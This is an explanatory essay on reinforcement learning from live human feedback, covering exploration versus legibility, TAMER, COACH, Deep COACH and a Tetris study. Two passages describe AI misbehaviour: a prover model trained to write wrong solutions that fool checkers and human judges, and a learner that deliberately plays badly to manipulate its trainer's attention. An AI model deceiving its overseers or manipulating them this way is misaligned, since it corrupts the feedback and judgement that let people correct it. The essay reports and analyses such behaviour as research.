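# Trading exploration for legibility so that overseers can judge a learner

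## Why is a learner that tries things at random hard to judge?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and changes so that actions that scored well become more likely. To discover which actions score well, it has to try some that don't look promising, so designers usually add some randomness to its choices. This works well enough when a computer does the scoring, but often a person watches the learner and judges or corrects it. Randomness makes that person's job harder, because an odd move may mean that the learner has learned something false, or it may be an experiment. One remedy is to make the learner's actions easier to interpret and accept some loss of exploration, efficiency or accuracy. The same trade-off appears in robots that reach for objects beside people and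 in language models that write out their reasoning.

### How the learner learns, and from whom

A state is the situation the learner is in, an action is something it can do there, and a reward is the number it receives afterwards. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, illustrate the terms with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari video game that is very hard for learners. The state is the picture on the screen, the actions are the moves open to the player's character, and the reward is the score. The learner's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, usually a set of probabilities, say 70% for left and 30% for right. The learner adjusts its policy to increase its total reward over the long run. Many learners do this by estimating how much reward will follow each action in each state, and they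 currently rate the action with the highest estimate best.

All of this assumes that someone has written the reward down. A game has a score, but there is no ready formula for whether a household robot has put the plates where its owners want them. Metz, Lindner and colleagues observed in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that for many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem. People can still tell a good result from a bad one, so the learner can take its feedback from a person instead of from a coded reward. Zhang and colleagues compare this guidance to that of a sports coach, who can help an athlete without being able to perform at the athlete's level. In the simplest arrangement, the person watches the learner act and signals "good" or "bad" along the way. Developers of language models more often show people two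 answers and ask which is better. A person whose judgements serve as the feedback is called a trainer. The broader term "overseer" covers any person or system that watches a learner and judges or corrects it.

### Why it tries things at random

The simplest way to act is greedy action selection, which always takes the action currently rated best. But the learner's estimates are reliable only for actions it has tried many times. As artint.info's *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* explains, a learner that always exploits what it knows will keep repeating one action and may never find a better one whose estimate is lower. One unlucky first try of the better action is enough to cause this. In a standard simulation of 2,000 random problems, each a choice among ten options with noisy rewards, a greedy learner found the best option in only about a third of them. A learner that chose at random one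 time in ten got more reward in the long run, but it took the best option at most 91% of the time because it never stopped experimenting.

Exploration means taking actions the learner does not currently rate best, in order to learn about them. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the learner picks uniformly among all its actions for a fixed share of the time, called epsilon, and otherwise takes the action it rates best. Its random picks are as likely to be a disastrous action as a near-best one. The learner can instead sample from its policy, so that it picks actions with higher estimates more often. The usual formula, softmax, makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimate and τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, an action rated two points below another comes up about 14% as often. Designers often reduce the randomness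 as training proceeds, so the learner is most erratic early on, when a trainer has the most to correct.

### What one odd move tells the trainer

Suppose a learner has four actions available in some state. It picks one uniformly at random 20% of the time and takes the action it rates best the other 80%. It therefore takes its top-rated action 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The trainer thinks there is a 5% chance that the learner wrongly rates one particular bad action best, and otherwise assumes that it rates the right action best. Then the learner takes the bad action.

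If the learner has the mistaken belief, this was 85% likely; if it does not, 5% likely. Bayes' rule, which weighs each explanation by its prior probability, gives

(0.05 × 0.85) / (0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.0425 / 0.0900 ≈ 0.47.

After watching the learner make the wrong move, the trainer still thinks the move was slightly more likely to be an experiment than a mistake. A greedy learner that has the right answer never makes the wrong move, so if the learner had been greedy, the trainer would have known it was a mistake.

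More observations make the learner easier to judge, and so does less randomness. The figures below use the same four actions and 5% prior, on the assumption that the learner does not change between observations.

| Share of random moves | Probability of a mistaken belief after one bad move | After two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (greedy) | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 80% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 66% | 99% |
| 20% | 47% | 94% |
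| 40% | 27% | 72% |

If 20% of the learner's moves are random, seeing the same bad move twice would be enough for most purposes to conclude that it is a mistake and not an experiment. But both sightings have to come from the same state, which may not recur for a while, and by then the learner may have changed, so the first sighting would be evidence about an old policy. The calculation also assumes that the trainer knows the share of random moves. A trainer who thought this learner was greedy would be certain of a mistake after a single bad move and would be wrong in 53% of such cases, while one who dismissed every bad move as an experiment would be wrong in the other 47%.

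### Misread learners and invisible corrections

There is good evidence that people do not judge each action on its own merits. If they did, the trainer could press "bad" after a bad move and the learner would benefit, whatever the reason for the move.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples. The dog then made three scripted trips. On the first two, a bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog avoided it by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest path that avoided it. On the third trip, every dog took the alright route. Participants rated each step on a scale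 from −50 to 50. The first step of the third trip was the same for every dog, but its ratings averaged +9.8 when the dog had been bad, −18.3 when it had been alright and −10.8 when it had been good. People were comparing the step with what they took to be the dog's usual behaviour.

What the trainer believes about the learner's policy affects the feedback, and the trainer can infer that policy only from the learner's actions. Seeing the policy itself would mean being able to "peer inside" the learner, as MacGlashan and colleagues put it. If a learner that already rates the shortest path best wanders through the green once as an experiment, a trainer who mistakes this for its usual behavior may later praise the long detour as an improvement. A better-informed trainer would have marked the detour down. The dogs were scripted and none of them explored, so this last step is an inference, though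 a small one.

The other harm comes after the correction, when the trainer wants to see whether it worked. In the worked example, a learner whose mistake has been completely corrected will still make the old bad move 5% of the time. The problem can be much worse with a learner that samples from its policy. Suppose a correction lowers the probability of a bad move from 50% to 40%. The trainer still sees the move nearly as often as before, and would need about 150 visits to that state to tell the two rates apart with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real drop. Few people will wait that long before repeating the correction or giving up. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues described both harms in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), when they explained the design of Deep COACH, a learner that always shows its trainer its best guess.

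In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people clips of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. One robot cleaned a room and the other pushed a box of medicine across a table. The researchers asked what the robots wanted, knew and did, and collected 816 responses. Some observers said a robot "mostly moves at random", or that it made no decisions and learned nothing. Others recognised trial and error. Observers' estimates of how much the robots had learned also rose from clip to clip, broadly in step with the actual learning curves. The experiment did not vary how much the robots explored, so it can't separate confusion caused by random moves from confusion caused by policies that were still poor.

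The misreadings follow a pattern, however. In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) reanalysed the same data and found that observers often mistook exploration for randomness, lack of a goal or failure to learn. In an example of the second harm, one observer credited the robot with knowledge gained over several attempts, then decided that the knowledge had vanished when the robot erred again.

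Their simulations also showed that a learner can make progress while visibly failing, a problem that greedy action selection would not fix. In a small grid world, a learner made some of its largest internal changes during the first 2,400 steps, before the reward it was collecting visibly rose. When a learner finds a reward, it has to update its estimates step by step back to the earlier moves that led there, and its behaviour changes only when one action's estimate overtakes another's. Acting on its best guess shows a trainer which action it currently ranks highest, but not which other actions are catching up. Hilpert and colleagues propose displaying a running measure of the error in the learner's estimates, which would not change its actions, but they have not yet tried this with human trainers.

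### Legible, predictable, checkable

Robotics research provides terms for describing readable behaviour. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) calls motion legible if it lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Motion can have one property without the other. When two objects stand side by side, a hand that moves straight towards the right-hand one is predictable, but at first an observer can't tell which object it is reaching for. A hand that swings out wide to the right reveals its goal early, but takes a route the observer wouldn't expect. Dragan and Srinivasa compare legible motion to the neat handwriting that people use when writing for others, which nobody expects to find in a diary.

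A trainer who watches a learner is mostly inferring its goal, or more exactly its policy, from its actions. Random moves weaken this inference because they fit almost any policy.

Legibility has a second sense when applied to text. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for reasoning that is clear and easy to check, and measures it by how accurately people with limited time can tell right solutions from wrong ones. A legible solution in this sense need not reveal how the model arrived at it. The reader wants to know whether the answer is correct, whereas the person beside the robot wants to know where the arm is going.

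In both settings, making behavior easier to judge may make something else worse. A greedy learner may settle permanently on a poor action, and a robot's exaggerated reach is longer than necessary. Kirchner and colleagues found that a language model trained to write checkable solutions to school mathematics problems got fewer of them right than one trained for correctness alone, a loss known as the legibility tax. The size of the loss depends on the method, though. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a second model that rewrites finished solutions into checkable form, which improved legibility without lowering accuracy.

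The questions for each of these methods are what the overseer gains, what the learner gives up, and whether the readable behaviour can itself mislead. A greedy learner that rates two actions almost equally behaves exactly like one that is sure which is better, so its trainer sees which action it chose but not how unsure it was. A model that writes text can mislead more actively. Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model to write wrong solutions that a checker would accept, and as the training went on, human judges became worse at recognising those solutions as wrong.

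## Why do some learners always show their best guess instead of sampling?

A greedy learner, which always takes its top-rated action, is easy to judge, but it may never discover that another action is better. When a human trainer supplies the feedback, the trainer can do part of the exploring by marking down a wrong move until the learner switches to something else. TAMER and COACH, two designs for learning from live feedback, interpret the trainer's signals differently. Greedy action selection suits TAMER but fits COACH badly, because COACH's mathematics assumes that the learner samples its actions. Deep COACH, the neural-network version, is nevertheless greedy.

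### TAMER leaves the exploring to the trainer

In *TAMER* ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), Knox and Stone (2008) proposed a learner that models how much feedback its trainer would give for any action in any state. If the trainer gives −1 where the model predicted +0.5, the learner lowers its prediction part of the way toward −1. In each new state, it takes the available action with the highest predicted feedback.

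TAMER considers only the next signal, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner adds up rewards far into the future. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already thought about the consequences. Someone who sees a Tetris piece land where it will block a row later can press "bad" at once, so the learner doesn't have to work out which of its past moves caused the trouble. This makes learning fast. In their Tetris tests, the learner cleared about 66 lines a game by its third game, when the best autonomous learner they tested cleared 5. The autonomous learners eventually did much better, with one averaging more than 586,000 lines after 3,000 games.

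Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, found that greedy selection provided enough exploration for many tasks, though TAMER does not require it. Suppose the model predicts +0.5 for turning left and +0.3 for turning right, and the learner moves its prediction a fifth of the way towards each signal it receives. If the trainer punishes a left turn with a single −1, the prediction for left falls to +0.2, and the learner turns right next time. The trainer can easily interpret this new move because it follows directly from the punishment.

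Punishing a learner's best guess to make it try something else works only if the trainer knows that something better exists. Knox and Stone say that the learner needs some other way of choosing if there are actions the trainer is unaware of or can't evaluate. A trainer who is content with a mediocre route will never punish it, so the learner will never show a better one. Still, *How humans teach agents*, by Knox, Glass and colleagues, notes that every TAMER learner before theirs had been greedy because trainers could use punishment to prompt something new. Their study also tested a Tetris learner that misbehaved on purpose. *Deep TAMER*, by Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), introduced a neural-network version that is greedy too. After 15 minutes of feedback, it often played the Atari game Bowling better than the people who had trained it.

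### COACH treats feedback as a comparison

TAMER assumes that an action in a given state deserves the same feedback whatever the learner usually does there. The virtual-dog study showed that people don't give feedback that way, and MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", around that finding. COACH treats each signal as an estimate of the action's advantage:

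A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total future reward if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, and V(s) is the expected total if it follows its policy from state s onward. Both usually give later rewards less weight. A positive advantage means the action is better than the learner's average choice in that state.

The same action can therefore deserve praise at one time and punishment at another. MacGlashan and colleagues show this with an example of three actions. If their values are 0, 5 and 10, then V is close to 0 while the learner nearly always takes the worst action, and the middle action has an advantage of about +5. Once the learner nearly always takes the best action, V is close to 10 and the middle action's advantage is about −5. A good action's advantage also shrinks towards zero as the action becomes a habit, which fits the common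 observation that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves.

TAMER can go wrong with a trainer who gives feedback this way. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They first taught it to stay by giving it many rapid rewards, which added up to a large total. When they later showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. The reward was smaller than the learner had predicted, so it lowered its prediction for staying until its prediction for driving forward was higher. In COACH, by contrast, a positive signal always strengthens the action it follows.

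Each design does best with the kind of feedback it assumes. MacGlashan and colleagues ran every combination of learner and feedback 99 times in a simulated grid world. TAMER did slightly better than COACH when each action was rated on its own merits. When the feedback equalled the advantage, COACH did best and 29% of the TAMER runs never improved in 100 attempts at the task. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues concluded in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) that designers need to control for the kind of feedback trainers give, since it may vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions. To deal with trainers' shifting standards, *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) turns ratings given within a short period into comparisons between pairs of behaviours.

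The two designs also differ in what they store. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes TAMER as a method that replaces the task's reward and COACH as one that guides the update of the policy. A TAMER learner stores a list of predictions, and the obvious way to use them is to take the highest. COACH stores a set of probabilities, which lend themselves to sampling, and MacGlashan and colleagues' published procedure does sample from them. Arumugam and colleagues nevertheless describe greedy selection as consistent with COACH.

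### Deep COACH step by step

Deep COACH controls a character in the block-building game Minecraft using only the screen image. Part of its network first learns to compress these images from 10,000 examples collected by a character moving at random, and then stays fixed. The trainer's feedback changes only two small layers on top, which turn the compressed image into probabilities for three actions: move forward, rotate left and rotate right.

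**The basic update.** Deep COACH uses a policy gradient, a standard method that adjusts the policy's parameters in whatever direction increases the expected reward. That direction is

average of [∇ log π(a | s) × A(s, a)]

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more likely, and the average runs over actions sampled from the policy. Deep COACH puts the trainer's signal in place of the advantage A. The signal is +1 for a reward, −1 for a punishment and 0 if the trainer does nothing. A reward makes the action more likely and a punishment makes it less likely.

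People take a moment to react, so the algorithm pairs each signal with the state and action from a few steps earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues set the delay at six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, for a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. In Minecraft, Arumugam and colleagues found one step was enough, but they also slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed to give the trainers time.

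Trainers signal rarely, and a signal often concerns a short sequence of moves. The learner therefore stores each reward or punishment with a window of up to ten steps leading up to it. At every time step it draws 16 stored windows at random and learns from them again, so a single signal contributes to many updates. Within a window, the last step counts in full, the one before it 35% as much, and the one before that about 12%.

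By the time the learner replays a window of past steps, its policy has changed. Deep COACH corrects for this by weighting each replayed step by an importance ratio, which is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the learner took it. If the probability has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2, the step counts half as much, since the current policy would choose that action half as often. This correction follows *Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Degris, White and Sutton, 2012), which showed how to improve one policy using actions that another policy chose.

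Deep COACH executes the most probable action so that the trainer can interpret its behavior more easily. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that the theory requires sampling, but they call the resulting loss of interpretability "a significant usability cost" and argue that the update still changes the policy broadly as intended.

**The entropy bonus.** The last term rewards the policy for having high entropy, which means keeping its probabilities close to equal. The whole update is

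θ ← θ + α × (average of F × e over the 16 windows + β × ∇H)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, α for the learning rate, F for the signal that closed a window, e for the weighted sum of the steps in it and H for the entropy. The weight on the bonus, β, is 1.5, which Arumugam and colleagues describe as high.

### What greedy selection does to the update

Greedy selection makes the importance ratios wrong. A greedy learner always takes its top action, so the true probability of that action was 1, but Deep COACH records the probability that the policy gave it. If that probability was 0.36 at the time and is 0.34 now, the algorithm gives the step a weight of 0.34/0.36, or 0.94, when the correct weight is 0.34/1. The step then counts almost three times as much as it should, and the error is largest where the policy was least certain. This is fairly harmless, because the signal still moves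 the action's probability in the right direction.

The actions a greedy learner never takes do more damage. The policy gradient is an average over every action the policy might take, and a greedy learner supplies only one term of it. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0 and 2, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, so its average value is 0.98. The policy computes each action's probability from a score. The table shows how the update would change each score, before multiplying by the learning rate.

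| Action | Probability | Value | Advantage | Average update if sampled | Update if greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 1 | +0.02 | +0.007 | +0.013 |
| Second | 0.33 | 0 | −0.98 | −0.323 | −0.007 |
| Third | 0.31 | 2 | +1.02 | +0.316 | −0.006 |

When the learner samples, the update strongly shifts the policy towards the third action, which is the best. The greedy learner shows only the first action, which is very slightly better than the policy's average. The trainer's slight approval therefore makes the first action more likely and the best action less likely. Correct importance ratios would not fix this, because reweighting can only help with actions that the learner sometimes takes.

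Sampling also protects the learner from a generous trainer. If the trainer adds the same amount to every judgement in a state, a learner that samples gets extra pushes towards different actions, and these cancel out on average. If the learner is greedy and always chooses the action it ranks highest, every extra push goes to that action and entrenches it.

The proof that COACH converges assumes that the learner samples its actions from the policy's probabilities, so it does not cover Deep COACH. Even with sampling, the original algorithm can settle on a worse policy than necessary because it ignores the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts. Shah, Halpern and colleagues showed this in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) and proved that a corrected version converges under three kinds of feedback, but that version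 also samples its actions.

Greedy selection is also an odd match for advantage feedback. A trainer who watches a greedy learner sees a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. The action's advantage relative to that policy is exactly zero, however bad the action is, so a trainer who behaved just as COACH assumes would never give a greedy learner any feedback.

Real trainers punish bad habits. When the "alright" virtual dog took its usual detour, people marked down its first step even though that step had an advantage of zero. Such punishment also moves a TAMER learner on to its next action, and it probably explains why greedy selection can work in Deep COACH despite the theory. When Arumugam and colleagues trained Deep COACH to find a target, the great majority of the signals were punishments early on for incorrect behaviour.

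### How a spread-out policy responds to punishment

Punishment is a practical way to explore only if it works quickly. Its speed depends on how far the top action is ahead of the others, and a trainer watching a greedy learner can't see that gap.

Suppose a policy has three actions, keeps a score for each, and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. The learning rate is 0.1, and the example leaves out the windows and the replay. A punishment lowers the displayed action's score by 0.1 × (1 − its probability) and raises each other action's score by 0.1 × that other action's own probability.

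If a learner gives three actions probabilities of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, punishing the first action once changes them to about 0.338, 0.342 and 0.320. The second action now has the highest probability, so a greedy learner will take it on the next visit. If the learner sampled its actions, the trainer would have to notice the first action's probability dropping from 36% to 34%.

If the policy gives three actions probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, the first punishment lowers the top action's probability to 97.99%. After 100 punishments it is still 97%, and after 300 it is 86%. Another action becomes the most likely only after about 355. The size of each correction depends on how much probability the other actions have, so the policy is hardest to correct when it most strongly favors one action.

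The entropy bonus keeps the policy away from the second situation. With a weight of 1.5, applying the bonus once when the top action's probability is 98% narrows the gap between the top score and the others almost seven times as much as a punishment does. The bonus reduces the top action's lead without changing which action is on top. Even if the trainer rewarded the same action at every step, its probability would level off at about 60%, and about ten punishments would then displace it. These figures are for the simplified example. Deep COACH uses a much smaller learning rate and a network in which a change for one picture affects others, so it would need a different number of clicks.

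High entropy normally makes behaviour erratic, but greedy selection hides this because the trainer sees only the top action. Arumugam and colleagues combined the two because the trainer then sees steady behaviour that changes soon after a correction.

It also makes the learner more vulnerable to mistaken feedback. With action probabilities of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, one accidental punishment displaces a correct action as easily as a deliberate one displaces a wrong action. Arumugam and colleagues wanted the bonus to stop occasional mistaken signals from biasing the policy too early. The bonus does keep such mistakes easy to reverse, and replaying older windows should help restore the correct action, but until then the trainer may see the learner abandon it for no apparent reason.

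### The Minecraft trials

Arumugam and colleagues compared Deep COACH with Deep TAMER and plain COACH on two tasks in a square room with a gold block in the middle. In the first task, the character started at a random place on a 10 × 10 grid and had to reach the block within 200 steps. In the second, it had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. The researchers ran five trials of the first task and three of the second. They recorded a score for the first task and the character's position for the second, but the learners received only the trainers' signals.

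Deep COACH learned both tasks in 10 to 15 minutes, with fewer than 100 feedback signals. On the first task, both algorithms reached the block consistently after a few attempts, though Deep TAMER needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour changed. On the second task, Deep COACH settled into regular circuits, while Deep TAMER stopped often and in some trials forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Late in training, Deep COACH sometimes cut into or across the middle of the room, but it nearly always corrected itself after a few more updates.

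Plain COACH did badly on both tasks. It sometimes became "locked" into repeating a single action, with so little probability left for the others that no amount of feedback could change its behavior. We would expect this from the 98% example. But the trials don't show that the lack of an entropy bonus caused the poor results, because plain COACH also lacked the replayed windows and used a simpler linear model instead of the small network. Arumugam and colleagues suspected that the locking came from mapping a complicated input directly to a few actions.

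The trainers were two of the paper's authors, who knew how the algorithm worked and what kind of feedback would suit it. They left tests with inexperienced trainers to future work. This gap matters a good deal because the argument for greedy selection is about what an ordinary person can understand from a learner's behaviour. The trials also didn't compare greedy selection with sampling. Deep TAMER is greedy too, so comparing it with Deep COACH can't show whether trainers found Deep COACH easier to teach because it always displayed its best guess. A direct test would have the same people train two copies of Deep COACH, one greedy and one that samples, and count how many feedback signals each needed.

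## Does exploring in front of a human trainer make the learner worse?

The Deep COACH trials left open whether a learner that shows only its best guess is easier to teach. Knox and colleagues had run a related comparison with TAMER in 2012. They wanted trainers to give more feedback, and suspected that a learner could prompt this by playing badly whenever its trainer stopped giving any. The learners that played badly on purpose ended up with worse policies than the learners that were always greedy. But the badly playing learners chose moves because they were bad, rather than for what they might discover, so the experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary exploration.

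### The Tetris experiment

The participants, undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin, each taught a TAMER learner to play Tetris. In this game, pieces of different shapes fall onto a stack, completed rows disappear, and play ends when the stack gets too high. The learner chose where each piece would land, and the trainer could rate the previous placement from −4 to +4 by pressing two keys. The learner predicted these ratings with a linear model, a weighted sum of 46 measurements of how a placement changes the board.

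Nineteen people trained a greedy learner. Another 30 trained a reactive learner, which made worse moves when its trainer gave less feedback. The remaining 30 trained a yoked learner, whose bad moves were timed by the feedback record of someone in the reactive group, so its own trainer could not influence when they happened. Comparing the reactive and yoked groups would show whether it matters that the bad moves respond to the trainer.

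After each piece, the reactive learner updated two running totals, both of which started at zero:

a ← 0.2a + 1 if the trainer gave feedback, or 0.2a if not

b ← 0.2b + 1

It took a/b as the trainer's feedback frequency. A trainer who rates every piece has a frequency of 1. After one unrated piece this drops to about 0.2, and after two to about 0.04. A single rating after a long run of unrated pieces raises it to 0.8. The measure therefore depends almost entirely on whether the trainer rated the latest piece.

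The learner then ranked all possible placements by predicted feedback and picked five: the best, the second-best, the one a quarter of the way down the ranking, the middle one and the worst. It chose among these at random, and was generally more likely to choose the worse ones when the frequency was lower.

Knox and colleagues had told participants to reward or punish the learner if they felt it was necessary. A satisfied trainer could therefore reasonably give no feedback on a good placement, which would make the reactive learner more likely to do something worse. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that feedback may taper off during training because the trainer is tired or has changed what they expect of the learner, but the reactive learner's rule treated both cases as neglect.

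To measure what each learner had learned, the researchers saved a copy of its model every 80 pieces and had the copy play 20 games. All the copies played greedily. Copies from the reactive group therefore made no deliberate bad moves during the test, so a low score meant a worse model.

### What the bad moves did

Knox and colleagues expected the reactive group to get the most feedback and to play best because it would have more examples to learn from. Neither prediction held in the full sample.

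| Comparison | Lines cleared by the learned policy | Feedback frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and reactive, full sample | Greedy better (p = 0.015) | No significant difference |
| Greedy and yoked, full sample | Greedy better (p = 0.024) | No significant difference |
| Reactive and yoked, full sample | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Greedy and reactive, successful trainers only | No significant difference | Reactive higher (p < 0.1) |

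The full sample excludes people who barely responded or stopped early, along with the people matched with them in the reactive and yoked groups. The "successful" trainers are those whose learners consistently cleared more than 10 lines a game. Knox and colleagues looked at these trainers separately because a deliberate bad move stands out only if the learner's usual moves are good.

Most learners ended up either playing well or clearing almost no lines. At the ninth test, 23 of the 79 cleared at most one line a game, 47 cleared more than 100, and only two were between 5 and 20. The group averages therefore depended heavily on how many people trained a working player. Of the 17 greedy trainers left after the exclusions, 16 succeeded. In the other two groups, both members succeeded in 10 of the 17 to 21 remaining pairs. If the members of a pair succeeded independently, about 70–77% of people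 in those groups succeeded, compared with 94% in the greedy group. The numbers are small, but the bad moves seem to have hurt performance mainly by making some people's training fail completely.

The same counts cast doubt on the frequency result. Restricting the analysis to successful trainers removed one person from the greedy group but around half of each of the other two groups. Feedback frequency was higher in every group after this filter, which suggests successful trainers generally gave more feedback. Keeping only the successful half of the reactive group could therefore push its average above the greedy group's even if the bad moves had no effect on how often people gave feedback. The comparison between reactive and yoked learners avoids this problem because the filter removed a similar share of both groups. The reactive group still got more feedback than the yoked group, but Knox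 and colleagues report no significance test for that difference, and each group had only 10 people left.

The paper's abstract gives no result for feedback frequency, but Knox and colleagues write in the introduction and conclusion that non-greedy actions increased it. In the discussion, they claim to have established the first causal connection between misbehaviour and a teacher's attention. The full-sample test does not support so strong a claim. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, nevertheless summarise the experiment as finding that a learner can get more feedback by lowering the quality of its behaviour.

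A companion experiment tested whether people train differently when they know they are training. Knox and colleagues told 27 people that the learner was learning from their feedback and another 30 that they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave similar amounts of feedback and produced similarly good players, and a Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" by a little over four to one on both measures. The instructions in this experiment asked people to respond whenever the learner made a good or bad move. People training an identical greedy learner in the main experiment, where the instructions were looser, gave less feedback. The wording of the instructions therefore seems to have affected the amount of feedback more clearly than the learner's misbehaviour did.

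### Worse examples or worse feedback?

Knox and colleagues suggest two reasons why the misbehaving learners learned less. One is that their examples were less useful. A greedy learner mostly shows placements it already rates highly, so the trainer's ratings help it choose among the best few. Ratings of poor placements help it tell mediocre placements from terrible ones, which hardly matters to a player that will only take the best.

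Such examples can also make a linear model worse. Suppose the model uses a single measurement, the height at which a piece lands. The trainer gives +1 to a placement at height 0, +2 to one at height 1 that fills a gap, and −4 to one at height 4. A line fitted to the first two ratings slopes upwards, so the learner correctly prefers height 1. The best-fitting line through all three slopes downwards. It predicts about +2.0 for height 0 and +0.6 for height 1, so the learner now prefers the wrong placement. A model with 46 measurements can fit the ratings more closely, but Knox and colleagues suspected that the same thing happened to theirs.

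The other possibility is that the trainers' feedback got worse, perhaps because the bad moves frustrated them. Some evidence for this comes from *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction* (Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues, 2021), in which people used the arrow keys to advise four agents moving through a Minecraft maze. One agent, which followed each instruction only 60% of the time, earned less reward than the others, and people found it more frustrating and less intelligent. In the version of the maze without hazards, people gave less advice to the agents they trained later in the session, except for this one. Its unreliable behaviour apparently annoyed people but kept them involved. Its low reward is weaker evidence that the feedback got worse, because an agent that ignores good directions will do badly however its teacher feels.

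Feedback can also be misleading when the trainer isn't frustrated. In *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020) had 900 people across six randomised trials watch agents play Atari games and rate them from 1 to 5. In all three games tested, people rated a middling agent higher if they had just seen a bad one, and lower if they had just seen an expert. The trials compared ratings of whole games, so applying the result to single moves is an extrapolation. If it does apply, a trainer who has just watched a terrible Tetris placement may praise a mediocre one, and a TAMER learner would treat that praise as a measure of the placement's quality.

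Knox and colleagues proposed, but did not run, a test to separate the effect of feedback quality from the effect of the examples each learner experienced. The test would keep every board and placement from each learner's training, replace the trainers' ratings with those of one fixed scoring rule, and train the models again. If the greedy learners' advantage disappeared, the quality of the feedback must have been responsible. If the advantage remained, poor feedback could still be the indirect cause, because bad feedback early in training leads a learner to make bad placements, which leave it with bad boards to learn from.

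### A bad move that is not an experiment

Reinforcement learning researchers usually class every greedy action as exploitation and every other action as exploration. Knox and colleagues argue that this division is inadequate when a person supplies the feedback. The reactive learner's bad moves were not exploitation, because it rated other moves higher. They did yield some information about placements it would otherwise not have tried, but it made them because its trainer had gone quiet, in order to change what the trainer did next.

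Knox and colleagues consider "manipulation" the least speculative name for this. They also suggest that the moves may have been a form of communication, though they don't claim that trainers consciously understood a message. Another reading is that the learner was punishing its trainer for inattention, which would fit comments from participants who had become attached to their learners. An earlier robot, built by Nicolescu and Matarić, is a clearer case of communication. It signaled that it needed help by repeating an action it had failed at.

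Designers can build a learner that acts badly in order to influence its trainer, and "exploration" is a poor description of this behavior whether or not the tactic works. The weak evidence about feedback frequency therefore doesn't affect this argument, only whether the tactic is worth using. Knox and colleagues caution that even a learner able to manipulate its trainer should not always do so, since the extra feedback takes human effort.

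Such a learner is also harder to judge. A trainer who sees an odd move already has to decide whether it is a mistake or an experiment, and now it could also be an attempt to get the trainer's attention. Trainers who know the rule can discount bad moves that come after they have given no feedback, but those who don't may try to correct a belief the learner never held.

### Other kinds of exploration

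The experiment can't show that exploration in general harms a learner with a human trainer. The thesis *Learning from human-generated reward*, which covers the same work, describes a learner made to "intentionally misbehave at specific times". The result may apply fairly well to the epsilon-greedy rule, whose random picks can be just as bad. It is less relevant to sampling from the policy, which favours highly rated actions, or to methods that seek out actions whose value is uncertain. The evidence also comes from one game, and the bad examples might not have harmed a model more flexible than the linear one.

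Few later experiments have varied how much a learner explores while people give it feedback. Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018) came closest in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, designing a robot to explore more when someone was watching. Its task was to push a cup to a marked spot at the edge of a table without knocking it off. While a person watched, the robot gave priority half the time to actions the person had not yet seen, and otherwise to actions the person had approved. When alone, it kept to approved actions where it could. The comparison robot used the same learning method but ignored whether anyone was there.

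In a simulation where the trainer was always watching, the robot that favoured unseen actions collected about 6% more reward during learning. This suggests that trying unfamiliar actions in front of a trainer is not necessarily harmful in itself. However, the simulated trainer never became frustrated or changed its standards. The robot also kept a separate record of feedback for each action in each position, so a bad rating for one action could not distort its estimate of another, as it can in a linear model. Part of the gain may have come from the robot's preference for approved actions.

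The trial with real people was too small to answer the question. Faulkner and colleagues dropped four of the fourteen participants because of robot or human error. Over the 20 rounds in the laboratory, the two versions earned similar rewards (p = 0.79). Both robots also announced the direction of each push in advance, which would have made an unfamiliar move less confusing.

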